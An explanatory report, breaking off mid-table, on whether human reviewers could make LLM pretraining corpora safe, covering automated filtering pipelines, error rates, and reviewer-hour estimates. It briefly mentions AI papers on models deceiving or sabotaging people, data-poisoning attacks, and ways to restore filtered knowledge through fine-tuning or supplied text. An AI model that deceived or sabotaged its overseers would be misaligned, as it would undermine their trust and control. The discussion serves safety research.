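# Could Human Reviewers Make AI Pretraining Data Safe?

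## What filtering a training corpus involves, and who reviews content today

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learns to do this in pretraining, the first stage of its training, by adjusting its internal settings to better predict the text in an enormous collection called the pretraining corpus. Developers measure the corpus in documents (a web page, a scientific paper, a file of code) and in tokens, the units of text a model processes, each about three quarters of an English word. The corpus shapes what the model knows and how it tends to behave.

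Some of the text is material that developers don't want the model to learn, such as methods for making a weapon. Removing such knowledge after training is difficult, so many developers try to remove the text beforehand. A safety filter is any procedure that removes documents or tokens from a corpus to make the trained model safer. Today these filters are almost entirely automated. Social media companies, however, have long paid large numbers of people to judge what users post. This raises the question of whether people employed in similar numbers, and on similar terms, could also clean a corpus, alone or with software.

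### How web text becomes a corpus

Most corpora start from the web. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) describes the standard approach as filtering text from sources like Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives unusually full figures for this process. The company began with 245 billion raw pages. Extracting the text and deleting exact copies left 97 billion documents, which the company sorted by subject and language. Excluding non-English text, these came to 111 trillion tokens. Deleting near-copies cut that to 53 trillion, simple rules about features such as document length cut it to 19.5 trillion, and classifiers cut it to 9.7 trillion. A classifier is a model that scores each document so that developers can remove those on the wrong side of a chosen threshold.

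These steps removed more than 90% of the text, but they select for quality, not safety. A clear, accurate paper on how a virus spreads between mammals would pass them all. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* questions whether quality filtering is needed when a developer has a great deal of computing power, and reports that models benefited even from documents with shuffled words. That doubt doesn't weaken the case for safety filtering, which aims to stop a model from learning something.

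*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 409,935,485 English web documents, about 500 billion tokens in total. The average document is therefore about 1,220 tokens, or 915 words. All the calculations below use this corpus because a smaller corpus makes the arithmetic easier to follow. It is small by current standards. Reflection's finished mixture, which adds source code, converted PDFs and other languages, holds 13.7 trillion unique tokens, about 27 times as many.

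### Four targets

"Harmful text" covers at least four kinds of material, and they make different demands on whoever has to find them.

**Dangerous technical knowledge** is text that could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that Anthropic built to remove such text. The text rarely looks alarming, and much of it is dual-use, meaning the same page can help both a vaccine researcher and an attacker. A reviewer needs to know enough science to tell a routine laboratory method from a dangerous one.

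**Toxic or hateful text** has to be judged by its intent. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) separates toxic pages, which promote harm, from topical pages, which discuss the same subject for a legitimate reason. A page that romanticises suicide is toxic, while a guide to suicide prevention is topical, though both may contain the same words. Its analysis classified 2.1% to 4.1% of the content in large web datasets as toxic and 3.4% to 10.6% as topical. A filter based on subject alone would therefore remove a lot of text worth keeping.

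**Illegal material** is defined by law, and the definition differs between countries. Software can recognise known files by comparing their hash, a short digital fingerprint, with a list. A person or a classifier has to judge whether new material is illegal.

**Text that may teach a model to misbehave** is the least familiar target. Chen and colleagues suggest removing AI research papers that describe how a model could deceive people or sabotage their work, along with documents that encourage such behaviour. A related hypothesis is that a model may come to act the way its training text describes AI systems acting. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites a paper with this hypothesis in its title, "AI discourse causes self-fulfilling (mis)alignment". A careful safety paper could do this kind of harm even if no sentence in it would trouble a human reader. Reviewers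 have to predict the text's effect on the model, and there are no established rules for doing that.

In the conference version of *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) suspect that filtering works better against knowledge of precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small set of documents, than against general behavioural tendencies such as toxicity.

### One automated pipeline, step by step

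O'Brien and colleagues wanted to train models without knowledge of biology relevant to weapons. As a proxy for this dangerous knowledge, they used a fairly harmless collection of 24,453 scientific papers that experts had chosen for the purpose. Both stages of their pipeline depend on that collection.

For the first stage, the researchers built a blocklist of suspicious terms. They had Llama 3.3 70B, a language model made by Meta, extract scientific terms that were unlikely to appear in ordinary text from 15,231 of the proxy papers. The model then checked that each term was relevant to biological risk. The researchers compared the proxy papers with papers on general biology, and kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in the proxy papers. The final list had 6,178 terms. Some are narrow, such as "filoviruses", the family that includes Ebola, but the list also includes "bioinformatics"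 and "microcephaly".

A program then searched every document in the corpus for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, 91.58% of the total, stayed in the corpus without further checks. The remaining 8.42%, about 34.5 million documents, were candidates for the second stage.

The second stage is a classifier, a small language model called ModernBERT-Large that the researchers had trained further on 198,184 labelled documents. It scores each chunk of a document between 0 and 1, and the whole document is removed if any chunk scores above 0.0105. The researchers set the threshold this low because they preferred losing harmless text to keeping harmful text. Even so, in a second, smaller body of text used at the end of the models' training, the blocklist flagged 9.36% of documents and the classifier cleared nearly half of those, so 4.96% were removed.

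The full two-stage run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end processors, and filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training. For the paper's main models, though, the researchers filtered the example corpus with the blocklist alone and discarded everything it caught. They tried both stages on that corpus only in side experiments.

No one reads the flagged documents at any step of the pipeline. Human judgement enters earlier, when the experts choose the papers that supply gold labels, which researchers treat as correct and measure other labels against. O'Brien and colleagues note that developers could add stages to make the pipeline more precise. One such stage could be a human reader. In second-stage review, people read only what an automated filter has flagged, while in exhaustive review they read every document.

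### Counting mistakes

Four quantities describe how well a filter works, whether it is a person or a program. Prevalence is the share of documents that are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful documents that the filter flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless documents that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are harmful.

Suppose that 1 document in 1,000 is harmful. This is an assumption for illustration, not a measurement, and all the later calculations use it. Suppose also that a filter has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 1%. For every million documents in the example corpus, the counts are:

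| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 900 divided by 10,890, or about 8%. The filter classifies 99% of harmless documents correctly, but about eleven of every twelve documents it flags are harmless because harmless documents are so much more common. Over the whole example corpus, it would miss about 41,000 harmful documents and wrongly flag about 4.1 million harmless ones.

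Real filters also flag many harmless documents. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a safety classifier marked 4.7% of documents as harmful. When the researchers rechecked 975 documents that it had rated severe, they confirmed only 2.7% as severe and found 61% to be benign. Typical false positives included domain registration records, safety data sheets and source code.

Precision also depends on the test set. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist had 98% recall in both of their evaluations, but its precision was 58% on scientific papers and 44% once they added ordinary web documents. More than a third of the documents in their full test set were ones they wanted to catch, so the same blocklist would be far less precise in a corpus where such documents are rare. Very low false positive rates are possible when the target is unambiguous. Reflection's detector for blank pages in scanned documents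 wrongly flags 0.06% of good pages, but blank pages are much easier to identify than dangerous ones.

An audit sample is a random set of documents that people read to estimate how well a filter works. Inter-rater agreement is how often reviewers give the same label to the same document, usually corrected for the agreement expected by chance.

### What developers disclose

Developers publish little about their safety filtering, and what they do publish mostly concerns software. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) surveys 55 technical reports and identifies eight kinds of filtering strategy. It lists only three models whose developers involved people in filtering: LaMDA, BLOOM and Phi-3.5. For BLOOM, volunteers drew up a list of web domains to collect text from. For LaMDA, crowd workers supplied prompts for a set of conversations labelled for harm. Neither task involved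 reading a corpus document by document. The survey found no mention of a filtering strategy for ten other models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3.

Developers who filter their training data often use crude methods. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most use simple rules, such as lists of web addresses and explicit profanity, that remove only a small amount of harmful content. Anthropic's weapons filter was more ambitious, but it was also automated. A classifier scored the corpus, and the researchers read only samples of what it flagged.

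The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The summary must describe the measures used to detect and remove illegal content, and the EU's AI Office could enforce the rule from August 2026, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. That month the AI Accountability Lab, in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), counted the summaries it could find and those it thought were overdue.

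OpenAI and Anthropic describe their filtering only briefly in their public summaries. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and states that measures against illegal content "may include" automated filtering, keyword rules, hash-matching and classifiers. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, has one sentence on the subject, which mentions "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". Neither company gives an error rate or the share of documents removed, or states whether people read any of the documents. The law's purpose partly explains this. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the requirement as a way to make training data more transparent and help people exercise their rights, especially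 over copyright and personal data. The question about illegal content does not cover weapons knowledge that is legal to publish.

OpenAI (2025) excludes whole websites known for spam, illegal content or harmful material before it removes duplicates. In its system card for GPT-5, a report published alongside the model, OpenAI mentions safety classifiers and its Moderation API, an automated tool for detecting harmful content. Reflection filtered out sexually explicit material and sensitive personal information for Beam, and plans to tailor detection to individual harms for later models.

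### What moderators and annotators do

Content moderation and data annotation are the existing occupations closest to reviewing a training corpus. A content moderator decides whether posts on an online platform break its rules. A data annotator labels material that developers use to train or test AI systems. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter on misinformation, describes both jobs. One former Facebook moderator explained that moderators have to watch disturbing videos to the end, rather than scroll past as a casual viewer can, and identify exactly where the videos break a policy. Annotators working on ChatGPT have had to classify distressing images and snippets of text.

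Both occupations are changing as AI takes over routine decisions. Platforms are cutting moderation jobs, and basic annotation work is giving way to specialist work. Advertisements for annotators with PhDs are now fairly common. The move to specialists matters for corpus review because a specialist could recognise dangerous biology.

Judging a corpus document differs from both moderation and annotation. A moderator sees a live, often short post with an author and an audience, and compares it with the platform's written rules. If the moderator lets a bad post through, a user can report it and the platform can still take it down. A corpus document averages 915 words and reaches the reviewer as bare text, and nobody will report it later. The reviewer has to ask what a model might learn from it, perhaps in combination with thousands of other documents, and a mistake can be hard to undo after training.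 Annotators are used to labelling material for models, but they usually work from examples that someone has already selected, where harmful cases are more common than one in a thousand.

The change of task is also a problem for moderation software. *Towards Safer Pretraining* found that existing tools, which were designed for sentences, perform poorly on whole web pages. From here on, "reviewer" means anyone who judges corpus documents for safety, whatever their industry background.

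### The two arguments

The case against human review rests on five premises:

1. **Hours.** A corpus contains more text than any realistic workforce could read in the time available.
2. **Money.** Paying that workforce would cost far more than a developer could justify, especially when an automated filter is so cheap.
3. **Errors.** Reviewers miss harmful documents and flag harmless ones, and when harmful documents are rare, even a small error rate produces a large number of mistakes.
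4. **Disagreement.** Different reviewers give the same document different labels, so their combined decisions do not add up to one consistent standard.
5. **Harm.** Reading disturbing material for a living injures the people who do it.

Critics often cite only the size of the corpus. *Towards Safer Pretraining*, for instance, calls manual curation "infeasible" for datasets of trillions of tokens. The other premises don't depend on size. Reviewers' errors and disagreements would still be a problem if a developer had unlimited readers at no cost, and harm to workers would be a reason for restraint even if the readers never made a mistake.

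Supporters of human review can argue that automated systems still struggle with context. RMIT notes that these systems have trouble distinguishing violent propaganda from news, for example. A filter for topical and toxic pages has to make such distinctions constantly. Supporters can also argue that a person can explain a decision and be held accountable for it. RMIT suggests that companies may need a human in the process for legal and reputational reasons.

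They respond to the problem of scale by saying that reviewers need not read everything. Reviewers could check only the documents a classifier has flagged, or they could label examples to train an automated filter and read audit samples to find what it misses. They could also judge sources instead of documents, as BLOOM's volunteers did when they chose which web domains to include.

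## How clean the corpus has to be

Every filter, human or software, misses some harmful documents. How much that matters depends on how many such documents a model can train on before it learns what the developer wanted to keep out. Researchers have measured this by comparing models trained on filtered and unfiltered text, and have found a large difference between knowledge and tendencies. A model has to get its knowledge of a dangerous technique from documents about that subject, so removing most of them helps. A tendency such as toxicity is less tied to particular documents, and removing too much toxic text can make a model harder to control.

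### Removing dangerous knowledge

The largest of these experiments used the biology pipeline described above. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the internal settings that training adjusts. Each model trained on a version of the example corpus, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality and more specialised text. The researchers compared three versions:

- The baseline model trained on unfiltered text.
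- The "strong filter" model trained on text without any of the documents that the blocklist had flagged.
- The "weak filter" model had the same web text as the strong filter model, but in the final stage the researchers kept the flagged documents that their classifier had cleared.

The main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of expert-written, four-option questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The researchers trained only until the baseline scored about 50%, compared with 25% for guessing. In a version of the test without listed options, the filtered models did no better than chance. With the options visible, filtering also lowered scores, though not as much as circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity when a forbidden topic comes up. Scores on common sense, language and subjects outside biology did not fall.

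The filter behind these results was imperfect, so at this model size a filter doesn't have to catch everything. If we assume that 1 document in 1,000 is harmful, the blocklist, with its 98% recall, would miss about 8,200 harmful documents in the example corpus, or roughly 10 million tokens.

Chen and colleagues measured a smaller effect with Anthropic's weapons filter. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which they describe as a 33% reduction. The figure makes sense only in relation to guessing. A model that knows nothing still scores 25% on four-option questions, so only the part of the score above 25% reflects knowledge:

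(30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 0.67

Filtering cut the model's advantage over guessing by about one third. Each score has a margin of 0.4 points either way, so the reduction could be as small as 25% or as large as 41% if both scores were at the edges of their margins. The unfiltered model also scored low on the subject, so the result is weak evidence about models that would score high. The filtered model showed no significant drop in harmless abilities.

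Chen and colleagues had no labelled real documents, so they tested their classifiers on documents written by language models. A large model given written instructions scored best, slightly ahead of a small model they had trained for the task. But when they combined the two as a two-step filter on the real corpus, the filter failed, and the resulting model did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained without any filter. They suggest that real documents differ from the synthetic ones and that harm is hard to define in simple instructions. Human reviewers also work from written instructions, so a good score on prepared examples might not carry over to a real corpus for them either.

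### How misses weaken a filter

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford directly tested the effect of labelling errors. They couldn't train models large enough to show weapons-related abilities, so they instead tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

They first compared two ways of filtering. A document filter removes a whole page, even if only one paragraph is medical. A token filter acts only on the words that a classifier marks as medical, either hiding them from the model or leaving them in the text without training the model to predict them. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering did less damage to the model's ability in biology. To filter this way, a human reviewer would have to mark passages instead of giving one verdict per document.

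Document filtering and token filtering both worked better on larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one thirtieth of the computing power. For the best token filter, the fraction was less than one seven-thousandth. Filtered models also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

The researchers then made their filter worse on purpose. Their best token classifier had an error rate of about 11%, measured against automatically generated labels. They flipped some of its decisions at random, so some medical words stayed in and some harmless words came out. Flipping 10% of decisions, for example, raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. The first small increases in error made filtering much less effective, but once the error rate was high, further errors made little difference.

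This pattern may seem odd, since each extra error leaves the same amount of text in the corpus. The explanation is that the proportional change matters more than the absolute one. The example corpus has about 410,000 harmful documents under the working assumptions:

| Change in recall | Harmful documents left before | Harmful documents left after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% to 98% | 4,100 | 8,200 | 100% |
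| 80% to 79% | 82,000 | 86,100 | 5% |

Both changes add about 4,100 documents, but the first doubles the amount of harmful text the model sees, while the second barely increases it. The first few thousand documents on a subject also teach a model more than the same number added to a large collection. Rathi and Radford found that the benefit of filtering followed a power law, in which each doubling of the error rate divides the benefit by about the same factor. Going from 1% to 2% would then reduce the benefit by about the same factor as going from 20% to 40%.

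That last step goes beyond their data, because their experiment began at 11% error. Random flips are also an imperfect model of real mistakes, because they leave scattered documents on every topic. A reviewer who doesn't recognise a branch of virology will miss most documents about it, leaving the model with a fairly complete account of that branch.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, studied much lower error rates. They trained a small model (64 million parameters) on simple stories in English and Spanish, and tried to keep it from learning Spanish. Since they knew the language of every story, they could leave an exact share of the Spanish text in the corpus. The model's ability to predict Spanish improved quickly when even a few Spanish stories stayed in, and a filter that missed 1% of the Spanish text performed visibly worse than a perfect one. However, Spanish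 made up a large part of the corpus, so 1% was still about 7 million tokens. A rarer subject would leave much less text behind at the same miss rate.

Shilov and colleagues also developed a training method that allows reviewers to miss more. It confines what the model learns from labelled Spanish text to a small group of parameters, which the researchers set to zero after training. Much of what the model learns from unlabelled Spanish text ends up in the same group. With 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, or 144 million tokens, the model ended up knowing only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about 1 million tokens. In a second experiment, on removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, the method took about 5% more computing power. If it works on large models, reviewers could miss far more harmful text without ruining the result, although someone would still have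 to label most of it.

It isn't clear whether larger models need cleaner text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that a small and roughly fixed number of planted documents can affect a large model. Shilov and colleagues infer that classifiers must become more accurate as models grow. But attackers design planted documents to have an effect, so the result may not apply to documents that a filter misses by accident. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, though they too warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from a few missed samples. The two views are compatible, because a larger model can fall further behind a model of the same size trained on unfiltered text and still learn more than a small model would from the same missed samples.

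### The price of removing too much

A developer can reduce misses by removing anything doubtful. Rathi and Radford argue that even a poor classifier can be a good filter if its threshold is set for very high recall. Such a filter removes nearly all of the target text and most of the related harmless text, but a large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what is left. When the researchers varied the share of tokens removed, more aggressive filters gave a better trade-off as models grew.

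There are two reasons for caution. The experiment used the researchers' best classifier at different thresholds, so it didn't test one that ranked text badly. Aggressive filtering also made the models worse at everything. In the example corpus, a rule that wrongly removed 30% of harmless documents would discard about 123 million of them.

The loss falls mainly on neighbouring subjects. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive weapons filter mostly hurt ordinary chemistry and biology. In the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues compared a filter that removed only biology articles with one that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. The wider filter removed more biology knowledge, because medical and chemistry articles contain some of it, but it disproportionately damaged those related fields.

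Removing too much data can also make a model harder to train afterwards. Rathi and Radford trained models with little medical knowledge to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones. The model with the strictest token filtering learned this well, and refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model. Document filtering, which requires only a yes-or-no verdict on each document and so is the simplest task to give a reviewer, worked less well. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

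How much text a developer can spare depends on how much it has. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* describes earlier work which found that repeating text brings diminishing returns after about four passes. A developer with plenty of computing power but too little text loses more from each harmless document it discards than a developer with ample text does.

### After training

Filtering offers no protection once someone trains the removed knowledge back into the model. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can try to do this by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of documents. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on papers about biological threats for 10,000 steps, covering about 300 million tokens. The models still had much less of the unwanted knowledge than the baseline. Defences that developers add after the main training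 usually fail within a few hundred steps. Some also weaken when a user fine-tunes the model on harmless text, which did not happen with the filtered models.

More recent results are less encouraging. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed the most medical fifth of a corpus, by token count, and trained models of up to about 1 billion parameters on the rest. At the largest size, fine-tuning on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers let the filtered model predict such papers as well as the unfiltered one. That is about 80 average documents in the example corpus, and about 1/3,000 of the text O'Brien and colleagues used.

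The two groups measured different things, which may explain much of the gap. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, which improves when the model picks up their vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues asked their model factual questions. The studies also differed in model size and subject matter. Even so, 100,000 tokens is very little, and a developer shouldn't assume that a clean corpus will keep a published model safe for long.

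Glarou and Jaggi raised the requirement to about 2.1 million tokens by periodically training the model to be worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They note that this makes labelling errors more damaging. If someone wrongly labels a harmless document as harmful, the model may be trained against its content, whereas ordinary filtering would only leave the document out.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that even removing every harmful sample doesn't determine how quickly a model can learn the subject later. An attacker still needs suitable text to train on, and O'Brien and colleagues think finding it may be the main obstacle. The WMDP data and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, even though they avoid truly dangerous information.

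A user can also bypass the filter without training the model further. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When they put the relevant abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. A model with web search could find such text by itself. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. Better reviewers would not help, because the dangerous text arrives after training.

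### Toxicity and other tendencies

With toxicity, the main risk can be removing too much. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web text from 0 (safest) to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of it. They then gave every model the same safety training, followed by fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, which tends to wear safety training away. Finally, they measured how often the models complied with harmful requests:

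| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All of the original text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe text plus rewritten versions of risky text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons on why the content is harmful | 20.0% |

Training only on the safest text made the model less safe. The researchers argue that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. But keeping only text with the top safety score also changes the mix of subjects, so the lack of toxic text may not be the only cause. Maini and colleagues brought the rate down to 8.4% by combining all their methods, including a special marker on unsafe passages. A person or program has to identify the harmful text for this to work, but most of the gain comes from what the developer does with that text afterwards.

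In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of adding toxic text instead of removing it. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on clean web text plus text from 4chan, an online forum known for offensive posts. 4chan's share of the data ranged from 0% to 25%, and the amount of clean text stayed constant so that any change had to come from the 4chan text.

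As the toxic share rose, the models became better at recognising toxic text. Without further treatment they also wrote more of it, at least up to a share of 20%. But they responded better to attempts to make them less toxic. One such attempt was steering, in which the researchers shift the model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity while it writes. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and lower is better:

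| Treatment | Clean text only | With 10% forum text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Written instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Li and colleagues think that a model trained on more toxic examples forms a more distinct internal concept of toxicity, which is easier to suppress without disturbing anything else. But strong steering damaged general language ability more in the model trained with forum text than in the clean one, and toxicity after steering rose again when the toxic share passed 10%. The best share for a larger model is unknown. Still, a reviewer who let some hateful pages through would do little harm to a model that is later steered this way, though those pages would matter more in a model released without steering.

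These results seem to conflict with those of the biology filter, which made models safer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that exposure to harmful text helps only with tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to help a criminal, which don't require a model to have learned any particular fact. They also tested models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that the filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones.

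Rathi and Radford offer another explanation for why models without medical knowledge could still learn to refuse medical questions. Such a model only has to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones. Toxic text mostly uses familiar words in harmful ways, so a model that has seen little of it has a harder time recognizing it.

The division between knowledge and tendencies isn't complete. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that filtering out whole scientific fields can have lasting effects, but filtering out toxicity or narrower scientific topics does not. A narrow target may be hard to remove because a model can infer missing facts from related text. This is a problem for a developer who wants reviewers to remove only the few most dangerous pages in a field.

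### Evidence from image models

Image models allow a more exact test of how much unsafe material matters. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same image generator on collections that differed in size and in their share of unsafe images. They then generated 10,000 pictures with each model, 9,000 of them from prompts chosen to produce unsafe results. With about 8 million training images, the share of unsafe pictures rose as follows:

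| Unsafe images in training | Unsafe pictures generated |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

The first 1.2% of unsafe images raised the rate by 4 percentage points, while the last 4.6% raised it by less than 1. As in the label-flipping experiment, each additional error does the most harm when there are few already. For ordinary prompts, the rate stayed around 1% regardless of the training data.

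The proportion of unsafe images mattered more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe images in the training data, 20.6% of the pictures a model generated were unsafe when the collection held 8 million images, and 26.2% were unsafe when it held 1 million. If text models behaved the same way, a developer could allow more misses in a larger corpus, as long as the miss rate stayed the same. The research on planted documents suggests this would not hold for every kind of harmful text.

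Even after the researchers removed every image that any of four automated judges considered unsafe, the model still produced unsafe pictures 13.6% of the time. They suspect that it combines harmless elements into harmful scenes. Fine-tuning the standard 0% model on entirely safe images then raised its rate of unsafe pictures by 8.7 points. Removing more images than necessary did not measurably affect picture quality. More nudity and sexual content in training clearly led to more of it in the output, but there was no such link for hate or self-harm, which depend more on context.

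### Tolerances by target

The law sets the standard for illegal material, and Friedrich and colleagues note that they could not legally have trained a model on it. Rathi and Radford expect their results to carry over to text that may teach a model to misbehave, but they did not test this. If misbehaviour is a tendency rather than a form of knowledge, the toxicity experiments may be a better guide. The table combines these points with the experimental results.

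| Target | Tolerance for misses | Tolerance for over-removal |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous technical knowledge | Low. About 98% recall was enough in the 6.9-billion-parameter models of O'Brien and colleagues, but small increases in error are costly when errors are few. | Moderate. General ability holds up, but neighbouring sciences suffer. |
| Toxic or hateful text | Fairly high if the developer treats the model afterwards, lower if not. | Low. Keeping only the safest text made models easier to misuse. |
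| Unsafe images | Low to moderate. The first 1% or so does the most damage, but removing everything still leaves unsafe output. | High. Friedrich and colleagues found no loss of quality. |
| Illegal material | Set by law, not by the effect on the model. | Untested. |
| Text that may teach misbehaviour | Unknown. | Unknown, but possibly low if it resembles toxicity. |

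## How many hours and people a full reading would take

In an exhaustive review, people have to read the whole corpus however many mistakes the developer can tolerate, because nobody knows in advance which documents are harmful. This formula gives the labour:

hours = documents × minutes per document × readings per document ÷ 60

An average document in the example corpus has 915 words. At 238 words a minute, a person reads it in 3.84 minutes, so one reading of the whole corpus takes:

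409,935,485 × 3.84 × 1 ÷ 60 ≈ 26 million hours

If a reviewer does 1,500 productive hours a year, that is about 17,500 reviewer-years, a reviewer-year being one person's work for a year. Each reviewer would get through about 16 documents an hour, or 23,400 a year. The table gives the reviewer-years for other cases, including a corpus 30 times larger:

| | Example corpus (500 billion tokens) | Larger corpus (15 trillion tokens) |
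|---|---|---|
| One full reading | 17,500 | 525,000 |
| Three full readings | 52,500 | 1.6 million |
| One look of 30 seconds | 2,300 | 68,000 |
| Three looks of 30 seconds | 6,800 | 205,000 |

The time needed for a full reading depends on the number of words in the corpus, not on how they are divided into documents. Each trillion tokens takes about 35,000 reviewer-years. This rate is convenient because developers usually publish corpus size in tokens.

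### How long a document takes

The reading speed of 238 words a minute comes from *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019), which combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants. It is the average for adults silently reading English non-fiction. According to a summary of reading research by Education Progress, most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, and the maximum under ideal conditions is about 800. The example corpus would take 23,800 reviewer-years at 175 words a minute and 13,900 at 300. People who read English as a second language are slower than average, so hiring abroad could increase the total.

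To finish an average document in 30 seconds, a reviewer would have to read 1,830 words a minute. That is more than twice the maximum reading speed, so a reviewer at that pace is skimming. Someone reading normally covers about 119 words in 30 seconds, or 13% of an average document. That is enough to recognise a recipe or a football report, but the reviewer could miss a dangerous passage, which could be anywhere in a long technical document.

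Reviewers might therefore skim most documents and read the rest in full. If they spent 30 seconds each on 90% of documents and 3.84 minutes each on the other 10%, one pass through the example corpus would take about 3,800 reviewer-years. This is probably the most realistic version of exhaustive review, though it relies on reviewers knowing at a glance which documents need a full reading.

Letting reviewers stop at the first harmful passage would save almost no time, because they would still have to read all of a harmless document to clear it. If 1 document in 1,000 were harmful, stopping halfway through each harmful one would save about 9 of the 17,500 reviewer-years.

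Reviewers also need time to decide. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, timed 25 professional moderators from Snapchat as they judged short text posts. The moderators spent an average of 18.14 seconds on each post. When posts came without an explanation, the fastest moderator averaged 6.58 seconds and the slowest 45.03, although none of them was a new hire. Because speeds vary this much, a developer would need to time its own reviewers before trusting any estimate. In the example corpus, every 10 seconds per document beyond reading time adds about 760 reviewer-years.

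Better software saves a little time. Calabrese and colleagues found that moderators were 1.34 seconds faster per post when the harmful phrases were highlighted and labelled, but a general description of the broken rule made no difference. The same saving on every document in the example corpus would total about 100 reviewer-years. Highlights might save more time on a long web page because the reviewer could go straight to the marked passage, but then the software would determine what the reviewer reads.

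Moderators' usual workloads are closer to the skimming pace. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood et al., 2026) cites a report that platform moderators process 600 to 800 items a day, or 75 to 100 an hour over an eight-hour shift. At those rates, the example corpus would take 2,700 to 3,600 reviewer-years. But those items are social media posts, and a reviewer clearing 100 corpus documents an hour would have 36 seconds for each 915-word page.

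Annotation projects are also small by comparison. Tonneau and colleagues describe their project as the largest manual annotation effort in hate speech research. Their 36 annotators labelled 540,000 tweets, with three people judging each. That is 0.13% of the number of documents in the example corpus, and a tweet is far shorter than an average document.

The formula also leaves out the work of checking annotators. The researchers hid four known examples in every batch of 2,500 tweets, and an annotator who failed to identify them had to redo the whole batch. A corpus review would need similar checks, as well as supervisors and time to train reviewers.

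### How many hours a reviewer works

The assumption of 1,500 productive hours a year is roughly in line with the little evidence there is. *I've Seen Enough* (2025), a study of moderators' mental health, includes a survey of 19 content moderators in the United States. They worked an average of 37.74 hours a week and spent 4.68 hours a day sorting potentially distressing images. Over 46 five-day weeks, that is about 1,740 hours of work, including about 1,080 hours sorting these images.

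The lower figure doesn't measure all the time they spent reviewing, and the answers varied widely. Most of a training corpus is also dull rather than distressing. If reviewers could still manage only 1,080 hours a year, reading the example corpus once would take 24,400 reviewer-years.

### Which inputs matter most

The total is proportional to the number of documents, the minutes per document and the number of readings, so doubling any one of them raises it from 17,500 reviewer-years to 35,000. Halving the documents or the minutes cuts it to about 8,800. The total is inversely proportional to the hours each reviewer works, so doubling those hours would halve it.

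Some inputs can vary much more than others. The table below changes one input at a time, within the ranges described above. The last row uses the 13.7 trillion unique tokens in the corpus for Reflection's Beam model.

| Input | Working value | Range | Reviewer-years for one corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
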